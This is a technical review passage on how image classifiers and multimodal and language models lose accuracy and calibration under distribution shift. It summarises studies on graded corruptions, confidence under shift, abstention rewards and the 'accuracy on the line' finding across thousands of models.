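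Training on both extremes failed for digits rotated by up to 80 degrees in steps of 10. Networks trained on upright digits and the most strongly rotated ones could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained on upright digits alone. Their performance fell at intermediate rotations and rose again at stronger ones. Rotation probably differs from noise in this way because noise only removes information, so features that survive strong noise also survive weak noise, whereas a digit rotated by 80 degrees reveals little about how it looks at 30.

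The third test used small colour photographs, darkened and made grainier to imitate poor light. Adding training images from level 5 helped at the milder levels, but adding images from level 10 lowered accuracy there and even on clean photographs. Passing a test at the highest expected severity therefore does not guarantee good performance at lower severities.

Large and varied training sets didn't guarantee a gradual decline either. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, is known for coping well with natural changes in photographs. Li and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognize clean digits. On clean digits, this classifier was as accurate as a network trained from scratch, but at the faintest noise level the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly behind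 at small and moderate angles and well ahead at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this type of noise is very rare in CLIP's training images, while rotation is more common.

A network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs was also brittle under noise, but it improved greatly when the simple classifier on top of its fixed features was trained on both clean and faintly noisy digits. The features must therefore have contained enough information to recognize noisy digits, but the classifier trained only on clean digits did not use it.

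### Common corruptions, level by level

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a much broader set of graded shifts by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. They scored a network on each kind of corruption by adding up its error rates over the five levels and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. They then averaged the 15 scores.

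Adding up the error rates across levels hides how the error rises from one level to the next. Error rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% have the same sum as 10%, 10%, 10%, 85% and 85%, but only the second set has an abrupt jump. Hendrycks and Dietterich also propose a relative score, which subtracts the error on clean images, because a network with a worse total may still degrade "more gracefully". On this score, a network degrades gracefully if its error rises little in total, even if the whole rise happens in one step. Networks became slightly less robust by this measure between AlexNet and ResNet, although the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%.

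*PRIME* (2021) includes accuracy at each level, averaged over the 15 corruptions, for ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with a much more varied set of training images:

| Training | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 60.6% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 27.7% | 18.0% |
| Varied | 75.5% | 70.8% | 66.3% | 61.6% | 55.1% | 45.9% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell steadily and substantially, by 15.5 points at level 1 and by 10 to 12 points at each further level. Varied training made the network much more accurate at every level, but its decline steepened towards the end. It lost less than 5 points per level up to level 3, then 6.5 points at level 4 and 9.2 at level 5.

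Varied training may have helped partly by making the test corruptions familiar. *PRIME* applies random changes to colours, geometry and fine detail, and some of the resulting images look like the benchmark's frost, fog or blur. On its own, the method raised ResNet-50's average accuracy by 15.8 points on the benchmark and by 9.6 points on another set of corruptions chosen to look different from the benchmark's.

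Averaging over many corruptions can also hide sudden drops in accuracy, because 15 drops at different levels average out to a gradual decline. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP on each corruption separately and found that one kind of noise visibly reduced accuracy from level 3, while another did so only from level 4. It left out level 5 because the corruption often hid the object altogether, so we could learn little about the network from errors at that level.

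### People and networks under noise

Comparisons with people show how much of a decline comes from lost information and how much from the network. For *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues had students and three networks sort pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog or bottle. The students saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Without noise, the network VGG-16 was right on 89.9% of the pictures and the students on 80.5%. When the experimenters changed each pixel's brightness by a random amount of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, VGG-16 fell to 44.0% and the other two networks also lost about 50 points. The students fell only to 75.1%, so the pictures must still have contained plenty of usable information.

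As the noise grew, the networks' answers also became less varied. At a limit of 0.6 or more, two of them called almost every picture a bottle, while the students kept using all the categories. The two networks' overall accuracy was close to the one in sixteen expected from guessing, because they got nearly every bottle right and nearly everything else wrong. An operator who knows roughly how often each answer should occur could notice such a loss of variety without knowing any of the correct answers.

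Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials. People were more accurate on most of them, narrowly for low contrast and by a wider margin for noise, blur and rotation. Networks then trained directly on distorted images beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill was narrow. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, were near chance on the noise used in the earlier experiment, and vice versa. Even a network trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise was right only 11% to 14% of the time on the missing kind, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

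A network may therefore work well under strong noise of one kind and be useless under another kind that looks much the same to a person, so "noise level" is not a single scale. The result also suggests that training on noise doesn't automatically teach a network to rely on overall shape, since relying on shape should have helped with both kinds.

These networks date from 2016 or earlier. The gap between people and newer models may be much smaller.

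### Generated shifts

Pixel noise is easy to control but unlike most changes in the world. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to produce more natural shifts. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Friedman and Chowers trained classifiers on pictures from one region of codes and tested them on pictures from regions further and further away. The shifted pictures still looked like ordinary photographs of the same classes, and people could barely see how they differed from the training pictures.

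Accuracy nevertheless declined, and mostly in a straight line. Friedman and Chowers measured severity as the average distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture:

severity = average over test pictures *x* of the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *y*) to any training picture *y*

Training on randomly altered pictures made the line less steep but still left a drop of around ten points. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference. A classifier trained on pictures from the whole range of codes showed no drop, although the test pictures were no longer out-of-distribution for it. The drop depended on how much of the range the training data covered.

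The straight line may partly reflect how the test sets are made up. Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test distribution's range that lies outside the training distribution's range. Suppose a test set mixes familiar pictures, on which accuracy is 90%, with unfamiliar ones, on which it is 60%. As the unfamiliar share grows from zero to one, accuracy falls linearly from 90% to 60%, and the average distance to the training set rises linearly. Plotting accuracy against average distance would therefore give a straight line even if each picture changed abruptly from familiar to unfamiliar.

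In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by following individual pictures. They generated the same scene with gradually more snow, fog or another of 14 changes, and tested more than 40 classifiers. For each picture they recorded the failure point, the lowest strength of the change at which the classifier was wrong. A failure point is the same as a failure threshold, except that the classifier may be correct again at a higher strength.

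Failures under snow built up gradually, but when the pictures turned into cartoons, most failures occurred around one strength, 1.5 on the benchmark's scale. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that, because "comic book" is one of the thousand ImageNet classes, a classifier shown a cartoon dog may switch to that answer once the style is strong enough. The sudden rise in failures would then come from the list of permitted answers rather than from fragile details, and many pictures would fail at about the same strength because they all acquire the same style.

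How abruptly failures increased also depended on the network. As pictures were made to look more like paintings, failures of the classifier ConvNeXt rose sharply at a style strength of 1.5, while those of DeiT3 rose gradually. Another classifier, ViT, did better than the others at low strengths but worse at high ones. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with noise.

### Current multimodal models

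Researchers have tested recent multimodal models at several severities, though rarely in steps as fine as those used for the noisy digits. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could transcribe 170 diagrams. The model transcribed 167 of the clean diagrams exactly, and all 170 when the test was repeated, so a difference of about three means little. It got 153 right with moderate JPEG compression and 160 with much stronger compression. It got 165 right when the images were blurred and 167 when the blur was twice as wide. Accuracy did not drop suddenly in this range, but it might at severities beyond those tested.

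*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images, at low, middle and high severities of corruption. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving towards its subject, lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 4.6 points at low severity, 11.7 at middle and 12.3 at high, so most of the loss occurred by the middle level. A blur resembling frosted glass lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 8.9 points at low severity but only 4.6 at middle. A corruption labelled "low" evidently isn't mild for every model.

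Accuracy can also fall slowly because a model barely used the image in the first place. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images until the outlines of objects disappeared. Average accuracy fell by 22.8 and 28.4 points for two versions of Qwen, but by only 12.4 points for LLaVA-7B. Many answers stayed the same even when the relevant details were gone, so LLaVA's smaller loss might mean that it relied less on the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. Removing the image reduced accuracy to near chance, but covering much of it or adding heavy noise reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

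The mix of correct answers in a test can distort the curve too. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of simple objects. As noise increased, they switched from "Yes" to "No" and accuracy headed towards zero, which can happen only if nearly all the correct answers were "Yes". With the same switch, accuracy would have levelled off at 50% on a balanced test and risen on a test where "No" was always correct.

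Models are becoming able to handle larger shifts of at least some kinds. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) increased the number of objects in a picture, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained far more accurate than other models even with many objects. The models were poor at predicting how their own accuracy would change as a shift grew. Of 27 models, 22 predicted almost the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three, while most predicted too large a drop under blur. For nearly every model, the average drop of the other models was closer to its actual drop than its own prediction was.

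Sometimes people can't see the decline either. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) includes a test of networks that label each part of a street scene. The networks' accuracy fell steadily and moderately as the images got worse, but the labelled scenes often still looked plausible.

### Scales, small models and artificial shifts

Severity scales are partly arbitrary, so it is hard to say whether a network is more brittle under noise than under blur. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tests medical models at 15 severity steps, ending with a black image, and notes that the step numbers only give an order, so step 7 of noise is not equivalent to step 7 of blur. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this by finding the lowest tested severity at which each model's score drops by at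 least 15 points. This makes the amount of damage roughly comparable, but it doesn't show how performance changes across the other severities.

The clearest examples of abrupt failure come from small networks classifying handwritten digits, which vary little. Photographs vary more, so the amount of shift that causes an error should also differ more from one image to the next. The gentler average curves on ImageNet are consistent with this. The digit experiments alone don't show how steeply a current multimodal model would fail if tested in equally small steps.

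Real shifts also seldom come one at a time. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on generated rain, snow and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, fastest in fog. Its accuracy on real photographs of bad weather was lower than on even the most severe generated pictures. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. If so, a network could fail in light fog that it would handle easily with a better camera.

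## Whether confidence falls as accuracy falls

An operator can cope with a steep loss of accuracy if the network's confidence falls too, because a rule that sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a person will catch most of the errors. But if accuracy falls only from 95% to 85% while confidence stays at 0.95, the network makes three times as many errors and the rule catches none of them.

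### Measuring calibration

A classifier first computes a score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = exp(*f*ᵢ) / (exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ))

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the largest probability to 0.99995 without changing the answer. The formula ensures that the probabilities add up to one, but they may not match how often the network is right.

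The usual measure of that match is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a network's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, counting larger groups more:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here are three invented results for a network that gives 100 answers:

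| | Answers at 0.95 confidence | Answers at lower confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 54 of 60 right | 24 of 40 right, at 0.65 | 78% | 0.05 |
| Shifted, confidence unchanged | 42 of 60 right | 16 of 40 right, at 0.65 | 58% | 0.25 |
| Shifted, confidence falls | 19 of 20 right | 39 of 80 right, at 0.50 | 58% | 0.01 |

Accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but an operator who acts only on answers at 0.95 confidence would make 18 errors in the second row and one in the third.

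A network can also have a low calibration error when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.78, its calibration error would be zero on clean inputs and 0.20 after the shift. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration error also depends on where researchers draw the lines between confidence groups. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

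### A proof that confidence rises

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can rise as inputs move farther away. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, whose internal units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that switch on the same units form a flat-sided region, within which every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has only finitely many such regions.

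Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of class *i* is

*f*ᵢ(α*x*) = α*s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

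where *s*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ no longer change. The class with the largest *s*ᵢ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns its growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.3α, confidence is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30.

The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest *s*ᵢ. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The requirement that inputs can grow without limit matters more in practice, because pixel values are bounded.

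Even so, the effect appeared at modest scales in their experiments. They scaled up images of random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled values to the permitted range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. These images are extreme, though, since clipping after scaling by 8.1 leaves almost nine in ten pixel values at their maximum.

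### Experiments in which confidence falls

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite pattern on eight datasets. As inputs grew less familiar, the outputs of most networks drifted towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

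best constant guess = the *f* that minimizes the average of loss(*f*, *y*) over all training labels *y*

The best constant guess depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. The best constant guess then gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, or 0.1 each for ten equally common classes. With squared error, the best guess is the average label. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which suits networks that predict a number along with its likely spread, the best guess is the average and spread of all the training labels.

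The experiments covered all three losses, two families of image networks (ResNet and VGG) and DistilBERT, a small language model. To measure shift, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simpler classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. Their shift score is the average probability this classifier gave that a shifted input was shifted, so 0.5 means the two sets look alike and 1 means it could separate them perfectly. For networks trained on squared error, they used that loss to measure the distance from the constant guess. For the rest, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is 2.30 when a network is completely certain and zero when it gives each class a probability of 0.1.

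The distance shrank as the shift score rose, under all three losses. The networks that predicted a spread gave a larger one as the shift grew, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that the networks' outputs just got smaller. Smaller outputs would, however, also even out the softmax probabilities. The evidence from text is weaker because, for product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and confidence is usually lower on errors even without a shift.

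Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features, the numbers that a network computes in its internal layers. The features of familiar inputs mostly lie in a small set of directions, and the weights of the next layer respond mainly to those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so less of the signal gets through, and it shrinks further with each layer. Each layer also adds bias terms, constants that do not depend on the input, and these determine the output when little signal is left. Kang and colleagues calculated what the networks would produce if the features in a late layer were all zero, and the result closely matched the best constant guess.

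Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to this drift towards the constant guess. Adversarial examples made from handwritten digits produced larger features than the original images, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The paper suggests that the attacker's search finds inputs that line up unusually well with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards the constant guess as the faces got blurrier, but away from it when the images contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, outputs can fail to drift towards the constant guess whenever a shift resembles a cue the network relies on.

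The shift score has a weakness too. If the "shifted" set consisted of all the red cars in the training data, the second classifier could easily pick them out, and the score would be high even though the network should do well on them.

### Large inputs and strange inputs

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shift. Hein and colleagues scale an input up without limit, while Kang and colleagues change the content of inputs that stay about the same size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every score by ten. If unfamiliar content shrinks the gaps between scores to a tenth of their usual size, confidence will be low at ordinary brightness. At ten times the brightness, the gaps will return to their usual size and confidence will be as high as for a familiar image.

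Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test photographs, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.738 on classrooms. Confidence fell far too little, since neither house numbers nor classrooms are among the network's ten classes and every answer was wrong. A threshold that accepted 95% of the test photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. When the researchers searched for small changes to noise images that raised confidence, the average reached 1.000.

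Confidence also depends on network design. Many current networks include layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the scores computed after such a layer stay within fixed limits, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization, a similar step that relies on averages from training, does not limit the scores in this way. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output bounded, and that without one, some training sets make it grow without limit. Bounded scores can still produce very high confidence, since with two classes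 a lead of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### How far confidence lags behind accuracy

A drift towards the constant guess lowers confidence, but calibration depends on whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, as well as classifiers for rotated digits, news messages and ad clicks. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased, whatever method they used.

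One method was temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number *T* before softmax. With *T* = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Engineers choose *T* on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Another method, an ensemble, averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.62. Averaging therefore lowers confidence when the networks disagree on an unfamiliar input, even if each network is confident by itself.

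The table shows calibration error across all shifted versions of three datasets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
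| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On the images, temperature scaling worked well for mild corruption, but its calibration error rose considerably as the corruption got worse. A single *T* can correct only one amount of overconfidence. If confidence is five points too high on clean images and 25 points too high on badly corrupted ones, a *T* that fixes the first error will leave much of the second. On the ad data, where the shift replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no scaling.

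Ensembles did much better on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. On the ad data, the ensemble made better predictions overall but was no better calibrated than a single network.

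An ensemble gives a warning only when its members disagree, but networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, built an artificial example from a rippling pattern. A model that had found the exact rule behind the pattern could use the training data to determine the answer for 56.3% of the distant test points. Ensembles of ordinary networks were confidently wrong on those points.

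### Making "abstain" the default

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier more cautious. In their experiment, a right answer earned a reward of +1, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected reward of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−4) = 5*p* − 4

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.8. It is therefore worth answering only at a confidence above 80%.

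In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the reward for each option, including abstaining, and chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0. On CIFAR-10, guessing one of the ten classes without looking at the image therefore earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The best constant prediction under the training loss thus favours abstaining, so a network whose predictions move towards that constant as inputs become less familiar should abstain more often.

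That is what happened on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. An ordinary classifier with the same options almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's lead grew as the shift grew. Its rewards came fairly close to those of a third method, an ordinary classifier that abstained when its confidence was below the ideal threshold. That method had an unfair advantage because Kang and colleagues calibrated it on the shifted images.

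The experiment shows that the choice of loss determines what a network falls back on. It doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than a simple confidence threshold, because the ordinary classifier had no threshold. In theory, the two could behave identically. If a network starts out certain and its output moves a fraction λ of the way to its constant guess, the predicted reward for its chosen class falls from 1 to 1 − 4.5λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.22. A classifier's confidence falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9λ, which reaches 0.8 at the same λ.

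### What language models fall back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar default in the language model Llama 2 7B. After learning from a huge body of text, such models are fine-tuned, or trained more briefly on examples of the desired behaviour. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers came to resemble those in the fine-tuning examples that had also been unfamiliar to it. For example, when the correct answers to all the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples were B or C, the model split its probability between B and C on unfamiliar test questions.

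In another test, Kang and colleagues made "I don't know" the answer to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions. The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, the model gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training a model to express doubt therefore helps only if the examples link doubt to unfamiliar questions.

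Rewards had the same effect as in the image experiment. With +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering has a positive expected reward only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, it increasingly guessed at random. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work showing that benchmarks usually give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero.

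### Calibration of language models under shift

A language model's confidence can be measured in at least two ways. One is the probability of its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The other is the confidence expressed in its text, such as "I am 80% sure". Either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, and users normally see only the second. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning, but training them to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes calibration worse.

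Stated confidence tends to be near the top of the scale regardless of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity nevertheless contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy. This information lies along a direction almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence, so a model can express near certainty in an answer even when its internal activity indicates that the answer is doubtful.

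Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Much of the evidence about distribution shift comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two such models to solve mathematical problems and state their confidence, then tested them on other subjects. Some versions received a reward only for correct answers. Others, trained with a method called CALIBER, also received a reward for accurate confidence estimates, given once before reasoning and again after answering. The penalty on the second estimate was the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a model minimizes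 its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. The results below are for the larger model, which has 30 billion adjustable numbers.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Calibration error | Accuracy, CALIBER | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 83.3% | 0.162 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 59.9% | 0.400 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
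| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.4% | 0.418 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.1% | 0.942 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

When nearly all the miscalibration is overconfidence, adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives the average stated confidence. For the model trained only on correctness, that average was about 99% on all four tests, even though its accuracy fell from 83% to 5%.

The extra reward helped a great deal, and the model was almost as well calibrated on the science questions as on mathematics. But its average confidence on SimpleQA was still about 45%. That was about 37 points lower than on mathematics, while its accuracy was 77 points lower. The four separate tests differ in subject and difficulty, so they can't show at what point on a graded scale confidence would start to lag.

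Finlay and colleagues also tested a simplified version of an earlier method that asks for confidence only before the model starts reasoning. Its calibration error on mathematics was just 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it was giving nearly the same confidence to every answer. On SimpleQA, its calibration error rose to 0.756, because a constant confidence is right on average only while accuracy stays the same.

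Other confidence measures also become less well calibrated under shift. One is to have a model answer the same question several times, take the most common answer and average the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this method had a calibration error of 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. An initial round of training aimed at calibration lowered these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, so the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions.

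*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested calibration methods on languages and subjects other than those used to tune them. When the language changed, the proposed method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when moved from one set of math problems to another, although it was well calibrated on familiar data. The relationship between token probability and agreement among the model's answers had apparently changed. Temperature scaling failed on the ad data in much the same way, since both methods applied a correction learned from one data source to another where it no longer held.

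## Comparisons of many models on naturally shifted data

Researchers can control noise or rotation precisely, but these shifts are usually artificial. Other studies use naturally shifted data, such as photographs collected later, tissue samples from another hospital or satellite images from other years. Researchers usually can't increase a natural shift step by step, so they instead test many models on both ordinary and shifted data. They then plot each model as a dot, with its accuracy on ordinary data along the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data along the vertical axis.

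In theory, the dots could be widely scattered, because the total variation bound only limits how much accuracy a model can lose. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy could have shifted accuracies anywhere within that limit.

### New photographs from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid online workers to select the ones that showed a given object, using nearly the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

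The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best ones generally lost the fewest points. This is evidence against one possible reason for the drop, which is that researchers had inflated the original scores by tuning their models on the same test images for almost a decade. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues note that tuning could still have inflated every score by about the same amount.

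They think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much image selection matters, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in the average share of workers who had selected each image.

| Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

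These three points on a degradation curve lie close to a straight line, with accuracy falling about 0.7 points for each point drop in worker agreement. But models scored almost 12 points higher on the original test images, which averaged 71% agreement, than on new images averaging 73%, so worker agreement doesn't capture everything that changed. Measurement noise may be part of the reason. With only about ten workers per image, some images get high agreement by luck, so a set chosen for high agreement will include images that are less clear than their agreement suggests.

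### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such different classifiers kept their order. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the classifier get the image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

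accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides (the probit transform) gives (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so a plot of one transformed accuracy against the other is a straight line. If the second set is harder but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. That loss lowers accuracy by far fewer percentage points when accuracy is near 100% than when it is near 50%.

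Published accuracies for six of the classifiers fit this well:

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
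| ImageNet, ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

Recht and colleagues conclude from the drops in percentage points that more accurate models are more robust. On the probit scale, however, the CIFAR-10 classifiers all lost about the same amount, and the best ImageNet network lost slightly more than AlexNet. Whether more accurate models are also more robust therefore depends on the scale used for accuracy, much as the steepness of a degradation curve depends on the scale used for the shift.

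Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They measured how well a straight line fitted the transformed accuracies with R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit).

| Ordinary data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
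| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new test set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the region with the lowest accuracy | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

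Training a CIFAR-10 model for less time, or on as little as 1% of the data, lowered its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data but left it on the same line relating the two. So if others have measured the line for a particular shift, an operator can often predict a new model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy.

The line also gives a fairer measure of robustness than the size of the drop. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the line:

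effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary data

For example, if every model loses 0.45 probit units, the line predicts 88.4% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 95%. If that model actually gets 91%, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

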